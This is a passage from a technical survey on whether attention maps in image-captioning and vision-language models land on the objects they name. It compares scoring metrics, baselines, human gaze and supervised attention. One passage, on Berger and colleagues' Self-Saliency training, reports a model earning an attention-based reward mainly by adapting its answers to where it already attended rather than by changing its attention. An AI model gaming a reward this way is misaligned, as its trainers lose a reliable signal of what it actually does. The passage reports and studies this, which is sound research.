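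The result depends on how the probability without the image is calculated. PaliGemma's decoder behaved erratically without an image, so Haley and colleagues trained a copy on captions alone and used it to calculate this probability. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Where It Matters*, instead ran the same model without the image, which is simpler but gives the model an unfamiliar input. *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens* (2026) keeps the image but adds heavy noise, and scores each token from −1 to 1 by the relative change in its probability. A substitute photograph keeps the input realistic, but if both photographs show a dog, the value for "dog" will be close to zero. Tanti and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing the test photograph whose features differed most from the original's.

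Zhang and colleagues found that most tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a Δ near zero, while a small fraction accounted for a disproportionate share of the total change. Averaging Δ over a caption would hide this pattern, so a figure should show Δ under each word.

The image's influence on a word also depends on the word's position in the caption. Tanti and colleagues measured how strongly small changes to the image vector affected each word's probability in nine-word captions. The effect peaked at the second word and again, less strongly, at the ninth. These words were nouns in 77 and 89 per cent of cases, respectively. The effect declined even when the image vector was added after the recurrent network, just before the output, so the decline probably doesn't occur because the network gradually loses information about the image. It is more likely to occur because the next word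 becomes easier to predict as the caption gets longer.

### Reliance on the image in current models

In a transformer, the closest counterpart to 1 − β is the share of attention that goes to the visual tokens. *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) scores a token's reliance on the image in two ways, by the attention to the image and by how much the output probabilities change without the image. The two scores can give different results because image information also reaches a word through the text before it.

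Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, blocked this direct attention in Qwen2.5-VL-32B without changing what the model had already computed. The model had to count objects of one colour. When it answered with the number alone, blocking attention from the answer to the image did not lower accuracy, as long as the question's tokens had been able to attend to the image. Blocking the question's attention to the image in the early and middle layers did lower accuracy. The answer therefore depended on the image but did not need to attend to it directly.

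When the model wrote out its reasoning first, blocking the image from the start of the answer reduced accuracy. The loss was about two thirds as large if the block began after 32 tokens, and small if it began after 64. In a related task, blocking the image before the model had written down the colours it needed reduced accuracy, but blocking it afterwards had no measurable effect on overall accuracy.

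The visible text explained only part of the result. Osaka and colleagues gave the model the same 64 tokens of reasoning in two runs and then blocked the image. Accuracy fell by 6 percentage points when the question had been able to attend to the image, and by 14 when it had not. They also caution that the model may use the image even if blocking it does not lower accuracy, since other pathways can compensate.

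In long answers, attention to the image declines. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) reports that it peaks within the first few tens of tokens, after which the model attends mostly to its own text. In *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026), removing the visual tokens after about 200 steps had almost no effect on accuracy. A one-sentence caption ends long before that point, so we can infer little from these results about its last words. Captions also seem to need more processing of the image than short answers do. In *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?* (2026), removing the visual tokens after an early layer harmed captions in every model tested but did little harm to single-token answers.

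Some researchers express a model's reliance on text and on the image as percentages, but the results vary widely with the method. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, used Shapley values, which average the effect of adding one piece of the input to many combinations of the others. In four models that answered questions about photographs, text accounted for 85 to 97 per cent of the total. The image counted for more when the models explained their answers. *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations* (2025) applies a different measure to related models on one of the same datasets and reports about 55 per cent for text and 45 per cent for the image.

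A model may need the image even when the image gets only a small percentage of the credit. Answering "What colour is the dog?" requires both the question and the photograph, and there is no single correct way to divide the credit between them. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) instead measures how many more questions models answer correctly when they receive the image. Across six open models, the average gain ranged from 16 to 45 percentage points. On one set of questions, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy fell from 56.8 per cent with the image to 6.1 per cent without it.

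## Measuring whether the map falls on the named object

A high grounding probability means that the attended cells contributed to the model's choice of a word, but those cells could lie anywhere in the photograph. Scoring the map against a box around the named object measures how well the attended cells match the object's location. The score needs a baseline, because even a map that does not depend on the photograph puts some of its weight on the object.

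Suppose a model with a 4 × 4 grid has written "dog". The dog's box covers the four cells in bold, which make up a quarter of the image.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Row 2 | 0.04 | 0.12 | **0.20** | **0.08** |
| Row 3 | 0.04 | 0.08 | **0.12** | **0.06** |
| Row 4 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

### The weight inside the box

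Liu and colleagues call the total weight inside the marked region R the attention correctness of a word:

AC = Σ αᵢ, summed over the cells i in R

For the example, this gives 0.20 + 0.08 + 0.12 + 0.06 = 0.46. A uniform map scores 0.25, because its weight inside the box equals the box's share of the image.

Liu and colleagues tested their own implementation of the 2015 soft-attention model on 1,000 photographs from Flickr30k. Annotators had already drawn boxes around the objects named in the human captions. The researchers enlarged each 14 × 14 map to 224 × 224 pixels, rescaled it to sum to 1 and added up the values inside the box. They left out boxes that filled the whole image, since the total there is always 1.

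| Phrases | Uniform map | Model |
|---|---|---|
| From human captions | 0.321 | 0.384 |
| From generated captions | 0.400 | 0.520 |
| Generated captions, small boxes | 0.120 | 0.248 |
| Generated captions, medium boxes | 0.373 | 0.537 |
| Generated captions, large boxes | 0.736 | 0.812 |

The human captions supplied 14,566 phrases. To get maps for them, the researchers fed the decoder the human caption word by word. Generated captions have no boxes of their own, so the researchers kept only the generated phrases that exactly matched a phrase in one of the human captions, which left 909.

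The model's lead over the uniform map is 0.06 with human captions and 0.12 with generated ones. This may be partly because the model computes its weights before it chooses a word. If the human caption continues with "ball" where the model was about to write "stick", the map scored for "ball" may highlight the stick. The matching also favours generated captions, because it removes most objects that the model named wrongly. The 0.520 therefore mainly measures maps for correct phrases.

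The small boxes give the most informative result, because on the large boxes even a perfect map could put only 1.36 times as much weight on the object as a uniform map. The model's map put 1.10 times as much there. On the small boxes, it put about twice as much weight on the object as the uniform map did, but three quarters of its weight fell outside the box.

Some of that weight outside the box may have been useful. In the frisbee example, the cells beside the object carried its signal, but attention correctness would count weight on them as an error. The score can also be too high. A surfboard lying diagonally fills only a small part of its box, so weight on the sand inside the box counts as correct.

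For a phrase of several words, Liu and colleagues take the highest score of any word, so that a low score for "of" doesn't lower the score for "a group of people". This favours the model over a uniform map, which scores the same for every word. If the model's maps for the four words score 0.30, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.50, the phrase gets 0.50, but the average is 0.40, the same as a uniform map scores when the box covers 40 per cent of the image. Liu and colleagues report that using the average instead did not affect their main conclusion, so this advantage cannot account for the model's whole lead over the uniform map.

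### The overlap between two boxes

Lu and colleagues turn the attention map into a box. They divide the map by its largest value, keep everything above a threshold and find the largest connected region. The smallest box around this region is the model's prediction. The score is the area this box shares with the marked box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover.

The threshold can change the score considerably, even for the simple map of the dog.

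| Threshold, as a share of the largest weight | Cells in the predicted box | Cells shared with the dog's box | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 4 | 2 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| 0.35 | 6 | 4 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| 0.15 | 16 | 4 | 4/16 = 0.25 |

On COCO, the average overlap was 0.373 for the model with a visual sentinel and 0.362 for the version without one. If two boxes are the same size, an overlap of 0.37 means each covers about 54 per cent of the other. Lu and colleagues conclude that learning when to attend also helps the model attend to the right place. However, the difference is only 0.011. The two models also wrote different captions, so the averages cover different objects (5,924 regions with the sentinel and 5,981 without).

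The paper gives no score for a map that ignores the image. Every value in a uniform map equals the maximum, so its predicted box is the whole photograph and its overlap equals the object's share of the image. It would therefore score well on large objects and poorly on small ones. The two models showed the same pattern, scoring well on cats, beds, buses and trucks, and poorly on sinks, surfboards, clocks and frisbees. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the coarse 7 × 7 grid, which probably contributes, but the same pattern would appear without any useful attention.

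Lu and colleagues also used other photographs to choose a separate threshold for each class of object, which can build the object's usual size into the prediction. If beds tend to fill most of a photograph, a low threshold for "bed" produces a large box, which is a good guess whatever the map shows. A fair baseline would be a fixed box in the centre of the image, with its size tuned for each class on those same photographs.

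### The angle between the map and the box

Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2022), in *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, treat the map and the box as two long vectors and measure the cosine of the angle between them. The box vector v has a 1 for every pixel inside the box and a 0 for every other pixel:

cos = Σ αᵢvᵢ / (√Σ αᵢ² × √Σ vᵢ²)

In the example, with cells in place of pixels, the numerator is the attention correctness, 0.46. The squared weights add up to 0.0978, so the vector of weights has length 0.313, and v, which contains four ones, has length 2. The cosine is 0.46 / (0.313 × 2) = 0.74. It reaches 1 only when the map spreads all its weight evenly over the whole box.

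For a 2015-style captioner on COCO photographs, the average cosine was 0.54. For comparison, Pandey and colleagues made maps with 20 of the 196 cells, chosen at random, set to 1 and the rest to 0, and these scored 0.24. From this they concluded that attention aligns significantly with the object's location.

But a map with 20 scattered cells is a weak opponent for a map with weight everywhere. A uniform map is harder to beat, and its score follows from the formula. With N positions, each weight is 1/N, and a box covering a fraction f of the image contains fN of them:

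- The top of the fraction is fN × 1/N = f.
- The length of the map is √(N × 1/N²) = 1/√N.
- The length of the box vector is √(fN).

A uniform map has a cosine of f / √f = √f with a box that covers a fraction f of the image. It scores 0.50 for a box that covers a quarter of the image and 0.71 for one that covers half.

The random maps reveal what a uniform map would have scored on the same boxes. Suppose that each of the 20 cells simply fills its own square of pixels when the map is enlarged. On average, a fraction f of the 20 cells' area falls inside the box, and the same calculation gives

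√(20/196) × √f = 0.319 × √f

Since the measured average was 0.24, the average of √f must have been 0.24 / 0.319 = 0.75. This is also the average score of a uniform map, so replacing every attention map with a uniform one would have raised the model's average score from 0.54 to 0.75.

This estimate depends on how the researchers enlarged the maps. Pandey and colleagues write that each weight corresponds to a square patch, which fits the assumption, but they otherwise mention only a standard method of upsampling. Bilinear interpolation would spread each random cell over its neighbours, flattening a random map and raising its cosine to about 0.44 × √f. A random score of 0.24 would then imply smaller boxes and a uniform score of about 0.54, roughly equal to the model's. Further blurring would lower the implied uniform score and could put it below the model's.

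The size of the boxes gives some reason to doubt the higher estimate. An average √f of 0.75 means the boxes covered at least 56 per cent of the image on average, while Liu and colleagues' boxes averaged 32 to 40 per cent. Either the COCO boxes were unusually large, perhaps because several objects of one class shared a box vector, or some smoothing took place. Under both assumptions, the comparison of 0.54 with 0.24 does not show that the maps were better placed than a uniform one.

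The paper's third score is a fairer comparison because both maps have the same number of equally bright cells, so any difference can only come from where the cells lie. When the researchers kept only the model's 20 highest cells and set them all to 1, the cosine was 0.43, against 0.24 for 20 random cells. The brightest parts of the map therefore fell on the object more often than chance would predict.

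An example in the paper's appendix shows that a poor map can easily look good against the random baseline. The object fills one quarter of an image. A "bad" model gives that quarter and one other a weight of 0.3 each, and the remaining two 0.2 each. This model scores 0.6, while choosing a quarter at random scores 0.25 on average and a uniform map would score 0.5.

Attention correctness, box overlap and cosine can also rank the same maps differently. The scores below are for the dog's box in the 4 × 4 grid, with a threshold of half the maximum for the overlap.

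| Map | Attention correctness | Box overlap | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's map | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.74 |
| Uniform | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Equal weight on the four central cells | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| All weight on one cell of the dog | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Equal weight on the dog's four cells | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A decoder may need only the dog's head to write "dog". Attention correctness gives the maximum score to a map that covers only the head, while the other two metrics score it no higher than a uniform map. For soft attention, correctness can also be read directly as the share of the context vector's mixture that came from inside the box. It is therefore the best of the three metrics for captioning maps, provided that its baseline is reported with it.

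### The centre of the photograph

A uniform map may still be too weak a baseline. People tend to photograph things in the middle of the frame, so a model that always puts its attention in the centre will often hit the object. In the last table, the four central cells, which can be chosen without looking at the photograph, have a correctness of 0.50, higher than the model's 0.46.

In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) measured how strong this effect can be in models that answer questions about photographs. They showed online workers a blurred photograph with a question and its answer, and asked them to sharpen only the regions someone would need to see to answer the question. These regions contained nearly all the necessary information, since a second group of people answered with 78.7 per cent accuracy from the partly sharpened photographs and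 80.0 per cent from the originals.

The researchers compared human and model maps by rank correlation. This measure sorts the cells of each map from brightest to darkest and compares the two orders. A value of 1 means identical orders and −1 means reversed ones. In the 2 × 2 example from the first section, the model's order is the dog's head, the legs, the bare grass and the sky. If a person sharpened the head most, then the grass, the legs and the sky, two cells differ by one rank each. With n cells and rank differences d, the correlation is

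1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 6 × 2 / (4 × 15) = 0.8

The score depends only on the rank order of the weights, so a nearly flat map can score as well as a sharp one. On a 14 × 14 grid, much of the score depends on the order of background cells with almost the same weight.

| Map | Correlation with human maps | Correlation after removing centred human maps |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.00 | not reported |
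| Two question-answering models | 0.25 to 0.26 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| Fixed central map | 0.46 | not reported |
| General gaze predictor | 0.50 | −0.06 |
| Another person | 0.62 | not reported |

The fixed central map and the gaze predictor both matched the human attention maps far better than either model did. The gaze predictor estimates where people look when they have no task, and it never receives the question. Most of its match with the human maps came from favouring the centre, since its maps had a correlation of 0.88 with the central map.

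To remove this effect, Das and colleagues dropped every human map that correlated positively with the central one. The gaze predictor's correlation with the remaining maps was below zero, while the models' correlations stayed slightly above it. The models' maps therefore seem to contain a little information about the question that the gaze predictor lacks. But the selection penalises any map that favours the centre, and the best model reached only 0.11.

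None of the three scores for captioning maps was compared with a central baseline, so part of the lead that Liu and colleagues found over a uniform map could come from a bias toward the middle of the image. A simple control is to score each map for "dog" against the dog boxes in other photographs. If the maps average 0.46 on their own photographs and 0.40 on the others, only 0.06 of the score comes from locating the dog in each photograph. The control also accounts for other fixed biases, such as the bias toward corners that Berger and colleagues found in recent models.

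### Where people look

The human maps of Das and colleagues record where people chose to sharpen a photograph. Agreement between two people's maps is only 0.62, and *Exploring Human-like Attention Supervision in Visual Question Answering* (2017) takes this as evidence that a correct map is difficult to define. A network trained in that study to imitate human maps reached 0.67 agreement with them, which is higher than the agreement between people. This is possible because a predicted map can lie between several people's maps and so resemble each of them more than they resemble each other.

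*Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (2025) used the same human maps to test two LLaVA models. The rank correlation between the models' focus regions and the human maps was about −0.20, and the overlap was about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. According to the paper, a model does not need to match human attention, so a negative correlation does not by itself mean that the model answers badly.

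In *Human Attention in Image Captioning* (2019), He, Tavakoli and colleagues used an eye tracker to record where five people looked while each described 1,000 photographs aloud. They then averaged the maps of a 2015-style soft-attention model over all the words of each caption and tested how well the average predicted where people had looked.

Their main score, normalised scanpath saliency, rescales a map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averages its values at the points where people looked. The 4 × 4 map has a mean of 0.0625 and a standard deviation of 0.047. If someone looks at the cells with weights of 0.20, 0.12 and 0.08, the rescaled values are 2.93, 1.22 and 0.37, so the score is their average, 1.51. A map unrelated to where people looked scores about 0 on average.

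The attention maps scored 1.13 for matching the gaze of people describing the photographs, much better than chance. SalGAN, a general gaze predictor that does not use captions, did better, with 1.62. It also scored higher on a second measure, with 0.68 against 0.62 for the attention maps, where chance is 0.5. This measure compares a map's values at the viewed points with its values at points viewed in other photographs, which reduces the advantage of maps that favour the centre of the image.

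He et al. also compared the order in which people and the model moved over the image. They cut each gaze recording into half-second steps, aligned the sequence of steps as closely as possible with the model's sequence of word-by-word maps, and found an average difference of 0.8, where 1 means no overlap. This number is hard to judge without the same measurement between two people. Half a second of gaze leaves only one or two small spots, which will overlap little with a broad attention map even if both have the same centre.

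Gaze is also a poor standard for judging the map of a single word. The participants looked at 96 per cent of the objects they described, but they described only 44 per cent of the objects they looked at. A person may look at the background before saying "dog", but a decoder's map for "dog" isn't wrong if it leaves the background out.

Tavakoli, Shetty and colleagues (2017), in *Paying Attention to Descriptions Generated by Image Captioning Models*, compared human gaze with maps built from captions rather than from attention weights. The maps highlighted each named object according to its position in the sentence. Better captioning models agreed more closely with gaze, with scanpath scores of 0.71 to 0.76 for four models and 0.80 for captions by people. The result shows that captioners name the objects people look at, and tend to name them in a similar order. It doesn't show that attention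 maps match gaze, because a model could name those objects in that order wherever its attention fell.

When He and colleagues used actual attention weights, they found no link between caption quality and how closely attention matched gaze. Across photographs, the correlation was 0.01 for location and −0.05 for order.

Gaze can still improve a captioner that receives it as an input. Speakers tend to look at an object before they mention it. *Generating Image Descriptions via Sequential Cross-Modal Alignment Guided by Human Gaze* (Takmaz, Pezzelle and colleagues, 2020) builds on this observation with a model that processes a speaker's recorded gaze step by step. The model's descriptions are closer to what speakers said, more varied and more natural.

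### Training attention onto the object

If annotators have marked the objects, the marks can also serve as training data. Liu and colleagues built a target map β that spreads a total weight of 1 evenly over the object's box, and added a penalty for each word that has a box:

−λ Σᵢ βᵢ log αᵢ

For the dog example, the sum without λ is 2.27, compared with 2.77 for a uniform map and 1.39 for a map spread evenly over the dog. A map with all its weight on the dog's head would get a very large penalty, because the dog's other three cells would have almost no weight. Attention correctness gives that map a perfect score, so the training target is stricter.

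On phrases from generated captions, the trained model's correctness was 0.579, compared with 0.397 for a uniform map on the same phrases. The model without this training scored 0.520. Correctness improved most for small boxes, from 0.248 to 0.368, and rose only from 0.812 to 0.826 for large ones. The captions also improved slightly, and BLEU-4 on Flickr30k rose from 20.1 to 21.0.

COCO marks the outlines of objects but does not link them to words in the captions. Liu and colleagues therefore paired words with object classes that have similar meanings, such as "boy" with "person". This method does not distinguish a girl from a woman in the same picture. It also matched "kitchen" with spoons and ovens at first, so they gave scene words a uniform target instead. Training with these rough targets still raised BLEU-4 from 26.9 to 27.6.

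Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that better attention produces better captions. They also sorted the photographs into thirds by the attention correctness of the model without extra training, and BLEU-4 was 28.1 in the highest third, 26.1 in the middle and 25.4 in the lowest. This second result is weaker evidence, because a photograph of one large dog is easy to describe and the attention map can easily land on the dog, so it would score well on both measures even if attention had no effect on the caption. He and colleagues found near-zero correlations, which also count against a general link, although they used gaze instead of boxes. The gains from training are more convincing because the two models describe the same photographs, but the gains are small, and the penalty may help in other ways, for example by teaching the decoder which features belong to which word.

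Boxes are expensive to annotate, so Li, Ebrahimpour and colleagues took their attention targets from the encoder in *Image captioning with weakly-supervised attention penalty* (2019). They used Grad-CAM, which maps the image regions that most increase a classifier's score for a class such as "cat". Training then penalized the captioner when its attention for "cat" differed from the Grad-CAM map. On COCO, BLEU-4 rose from 31.3 to 31.4, a change so small that another training run might reverse it. On historical family photographs, it rose from 48.8 to 52.8.

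Li and colleagues suggest that Grad-CAM works better on the family photographs because the people in them are often large and central. If so, a fixed central target might have helped as much, but they did not test one. They report only caption scores, so their results do not show whether the maps moved closer to the objects.

Restricting attention to places that attract the eye can also improve captions. In work by He and colleagues, using a gaze predictor to do this raised CIDEr on COCO from 0.81 to 0.91. A predictor trained on the gaze of people who viewed photographs without describing them gave 0.89, so most of the gain did not depend on where people look when they write captions. Tavakoli and colleagues emphasised eye-catching regions in a different way and found no significant gain on COCO.

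A recent experiment shows that a model can satisfy such a training goal without moving its attention. Berger and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B with Self-Saliency. When the model writes a sentence about something in the image, a separate network draws boxes around the objects mentioned. The model receives a reward if the average attention inside those boxes is high relative to the highest attention on any image patch. The reward uses two attention heads, chosen because high scores in these heads had correlated with correct answers.

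The model can earn more reward by attending to the regions it mentions or by mentioning regions it already attends to. To tell these apart, Berger and colleagues fed the same 200 answers through the model before and after training. In the two rewarded heads, the share of attention inside the boxes was 0.462 both times. Across all heads of that layer, it rose only from 0.612 to 0.621. The model's own answers changed much more, shrinking from an average of 230 tokens to 150 and referring to larger regions, which attention is more likely to fall inside. They conclude that the model mainly adapted its text to its attention.

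The regions covered more than half of the image on average, so a uniform map would have scored above 0.5. The two rewarded heads probably still scored below that after training.

Self-Saliency raised the average score over 25 benchmarks to 64.3, compared with 63.5 for the same training without the attention reward. Rewarding attention to a fixed rectangle in the centre of the image gave 63.4, so a shift of attention towards the middle does not explain the gain.

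### Whether a better-placed map explains more

A model built to locate objects is a better choice than an attention map for someone who only wants to know where an object is. *Vision-Language Grounding as Bidirectional Concept Correspondence* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents one that takes a photograph and a caption, identifies which words refer to something visible and outlines each object. On Flickr30k, it scored 91.4 out of 100 for finding both the words and the matching outlines. Such a model can also mark objects in new photographs, so attention maps can be scored without people drawing new boxes.

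An attention map is meant to show what the captioner used, which an object locator cannot show. A map with a correctness of 0.58 is more plausible than one with 0.52, but it could be either more or less faithful to what the captioner used.

There is some reason to expect that training attention to fall on the named object makes the map more faithful. In a soft-attention model, moving weight onto a dog changes the context vector, so more of the dog's features enter the decoder. If the captions also improve, the decoder is probably using some of those features.

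However, the penalty acts on the attention weights, and the decoder can still ignore the image features they select. If the model recognises the dog mainly from the lead in a man's hand, its map without the penalty might be bright on the lead. With the penalty, the map will tend to cover the dog whatever the model relied on, which makes it less useful for understanding a mistake.

The ordinary model was never told where the objects were, so any alignment reflected in its score of 0.520 came from learning to predict words. The model trained on the boxes scored 0.579, which mostly shows that it learned the alignment it was trained to produce. Accuracy doesn't show whether a model's attention falls on the relevant part of the input, since Pandey and colleagues built classifiers that gave the right answer while their attention favoured an irrelevant part.

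Testing whether supervised maps are more faithful would require hiding the highlighted region in both versions of the model and comparing how much the word's probability falls. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Li and colleagues ran this comparison.

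## How an accurate model can attend to the wrong place

Training changes a captioner's attention weights only in ways that make the right words more probable. If a model can produce the right word with a badly placed attention map, nothing in the training data corrects the map. This is hard to study with photographs, because the word "dog" can depend on the dog, the lead and the park together. Pandey and colleagues therefore built an artificial task in which exactly one part of the input matters.

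### One segment decides the label

Each input is a mosaic of several segments. A single foreground segment determines the label, and the others are random background. The training data contain the mosaics and their labels but not the position of the foreground.

The model consists of two networks. A focus network scores each segment on its own, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. A classification network then receives only the weighted mixture of the segments and predicts the label. Soft attention in a captioning model works the same way, but with grid cells instead of segments and the next word instead of a label. The researchers know which segment is the foreground, so they can count how often it gets the highest weight. Picking one of the nine segments at random would find the foreground 11 per cent of the time.

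### Three ways to be right with the wrong weights

Pandey and colleagues used points in a plane as segments to make the errors visible, with nine points per mosaic and 200 mosaics for training. They found three kinds of error, and in all of them the trained model labelled every mosaic correctly but focused correctly only about 70 per cent of the time.

A focus network can wrongly treat one class as background. In an example with three classes, it scored two above the background and the third below it. When a mosaic contained the third class, most of the weight went to background segments. The resulting mixtures still fell in a separate region, and the classifier learned to give that region the right label. Accuracy was 100 per cent and correct focus about 67 per cent, as expected when the focus is right for two of three classes. A pair of equally simple networks could have solved the task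 with perfect focus, but training ended at a different solution. Pandey and colleagues compare the result to a model that recognises a dog while its attention is on a patch of blue sky.

Bai, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, describe a related problem they call combinatorial shortcuts. The pattern of weights can itself carry information that later layers use, so a high weight on a comma doesn't necessarily mean the comma was important.

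Two wrong networks can also compensate for each other's errors. In the second example, no straight line separated foreground from background, so a linear focus network could not be right for every mosaic. A linear classifier fitted to its faulty mixtures still reached 100 per cent accuracy, although the focus was again only about 67 per cent correct. More training would not improve this map, because the focus network is too simple.

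The third kind of error comes from a classifier that is strong enough to work with little help from the focus network. Before training, the focus network weights all segments roughly equally. In an example with six classes, a two-layer classifier learned to tell the classes apart from these near-uniform mixtures of segments before the focus network had learned to find the foreground. After training, the focus network favoured the background for three of the six classes, although a very simple rule would have picked out the foreground every time.

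### A near-uniform mixture in numbers

Suppose each mosaic contains either a dog, with the vector (9, 0), or a cat, with the vector (0, 9), along with eight background segments of (0, 0). The classifier multiplies the mixture by a learned number k and applies a softmax to get the probabilities of "dog" and "cat". For a mosaic with a dog, the results are:

| Weight on the dog | Highest weight on a background segment | Mixture | P("dog") with k = 0.5 | P("dog") with k = 10 |
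|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | (9, 0) | 0.989 | 1.000 |
| 0.111 | 0.111 | (1, 0) | 0.622 | 1.000 |
| 0.06 | 0.52 | (0.54, 0) | 0.567 | 0.996 |

Early in training, when k is small, moving all the weight from a uniform map onto the dog raises the probability of "dog" from 0.622 to 0.989, so training shifts weight toward the dog. But training can also raise k. Once k reaches 10, the uniform map is already good enough that training barely shifts the weight. Even the map in the last row makes "dog" nearly certain, although one background segment has almost nine times the dog's weight.

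The example would also work if the background weren't empty. If the background numbers had any values between −0.2 and 0.2, the mixture in the last row would have at least 0.35 in the first place and at most 0.19 in the second, so the model would still output "dog".

### How the pressure on the map fades

Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2023), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Attention Networks*, measured how the training incentive to attend to the foreground weakens. They fixed the foreground's weight at a chosen value, shared the rest equally among the background segments and trained only the classifier. With soft attention, the training loss eventually approached zero even when the foreground's weight was well below 1. They then calculated how much the loss would fall if that weight rose by 0.01. This reduction shrank as the weight grew, and became negligible as the weight approached 1.

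With hard attention, by contrast, the classifier receives one segment at a time. A background segment can occur with any label, so the loss cannot reach zero until all the weight is on the foreground. The training signal for improving the focus is weak at first and grows once the focus is partly right. In mosaics of five small photographs, hard attention therefore tended to choose a photograph confidently, whether or not it was the foreground. Soft attention was often unsure which photograph was the foreground, even when the model was confident of the label.

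Vashisht and Ramaswamy trained with soft attention first and then with hard attention. On the five-photograph mosaics, the share of cases in which the model was confidently right about both the label and the focus rose from 37.1 per cent with soft attention alone to 59.0 per cent, and accuracy rose from 75.3 to 76.6 per cent. In a captioner trained on COCO, a looser version of the measure, based on the overlap between the map and the object's box, rose only from 23.2 to 24.2 per cent, while BLEU-4 fell from 20.9 to 20.4.

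### Sparse weights and deeper features

Pandey and colleagues noticed that the toy models usually spread their weights over many segments when they got the label right but the focus wrong. Forcing the model to concentrate its weights might therefore correct the focus. They tested this on mosaics of nine small photographs, with a car, plane or bird as the foreground and images from seven other classes as the background.

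One method adds a term to the training loss that penalizes spread-out weights. Another replaces the softmax with sparsemax, which gives the set of weights closest to the raw scores and can make some of them exactly zero. For scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1, softmax gives 0.45, 0.37 and 0.18, while sparsemax gives 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Spherical softmax squares the scores and divides each square by the sum of the squares.

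The researchers also varied whether the model mixes the photographs' pixels directly or the features that the focus network computes in its sixth layer. Mixing features is closer to what a captioner does.

| Attention | Accuracy, mixing pixels | Correct focus, mixing pixels | Accuracy, mixing features | Correct focus, mixing features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 95.0 | 79.8 | 95.1 | 86.2 |
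| Softmax with penalty | 94.8 | 80.0 | 95.4 | 83.6 |
| Sparsemax | 95.8 | 91.4 | 94.2 | 85.5 |
| Spherical softmax | 95.2 | 91.1 | 95.1 | 91.3 |
| Hard attention | 92.1 | 87.6 | 74.5 | 86.5 |

Models with almost the same accuracy differ by more than 11 percentage points in correct focus, so a good score on the task is weak evidence that a model attends to the right place. Sparsemax helped when the model mixed pixels but not when it mixed features. The penalty concentrated the weights without moving them to better places.

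Mixing deeper features improved the plain softmax model's correct focus by 6 points here and by 9 points, from 77.8 to 87.0 per cent, on a second dataset of artificial points. Sparsemax gave no gain on that second dataset, so deeper features are the more dependable remedy for ordinary soft attention. Even with them, the model still focused on a background photograph in about one mosaic out of seven.

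The hard-attention results on the artificial points should be read with caution. The paper reports 97.3 per cent accuracy with only 12.1 per cent correct focus. If the classifier received only the highest-scoring segment, as the paper describes, it would usually have seen a background point, and its accuracy could have been at most about 45 per cent.

### The dispute over attention in text models

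Researchers who study text had already argued about whether attention weights explain a prediction. Their models typically process a text with a bidirectional LSTM, compute one weight per word and use the weighted sum of the LSTM's outputs to classify the text.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain the output, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should give a different output. To test the agreement, they compared the ranking of words by weight with rankings by gradient and by how much the output changed when the word was removed. On film reviews, the average rank correlation was about 0.37 with the gradient ranking and 0.30 with the removal ranking. With a simpler encoder that processed each word separately, the correlation with the gradient ranking was about 0.65.

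They then kept the trained model fixed and changed only the attention weights. Shuffling the weights 100 times often made little difference to the output, even when one word had originally received most of the attention. They also searched, for each text, for weights as different as possible from the originals that would change the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the new ones highlighted "was", but the prediction stayed the same. An exception was diabetes detection in hospital notes, where moving the weights did change the output when the model found the disease, probably because a few words revealed the diagnosis.

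In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) asked only whether attention weights rank the attention layer's input vectors by importance. They set selected weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1 and ran the final layers again. Removing the highest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one. But in 84 to 90 per cent of the texts in their four datasets, neither removal changed the class predicted by a model that attended to whole sentences.

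Serrano and Smith also removed vectors one after another, from the highest attention weight down, until the predicted class changed. If the weights ranked the vectors well by importance, this should take few removals. Ranking the vectors by gradient often took fewer. In every model with an encoder that mixed neighbouring words or sentences, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. In models without such an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better. They conclude that attention weights are a noisy guide to importance.

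In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected to the search for alternative weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned jointly with the rest of the model, so weights inserted by hand may be ones that no trained model would produce. They also argued that an explanation can be valid without being the only one. A two-class classifier reduces a whole review, on average 179 words long, to a single number, so it is unsurprising that many sets of weights give the same result.

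They proposed four tests of their own:

- **Equal weights.** They trained the model with all weights fixed at the same value. On two news datasets this cost less than 0.01 in F1, a score from 0 to 1 that counts both missed and false detections. The model did not need attention there, so its weights could explain little. For diabetes, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
- **Different starting points.** They trained eight models from different random starting values. In some cases, such as hospital notes without diabetes, the weights varied widely between these ordinary models, which makes the different weights found by a search less remarkable.
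- **Borrowed weights.** They gave the LSTM's weights to a simple network that reads each word separately. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the borrowed weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.863 with equal weights.
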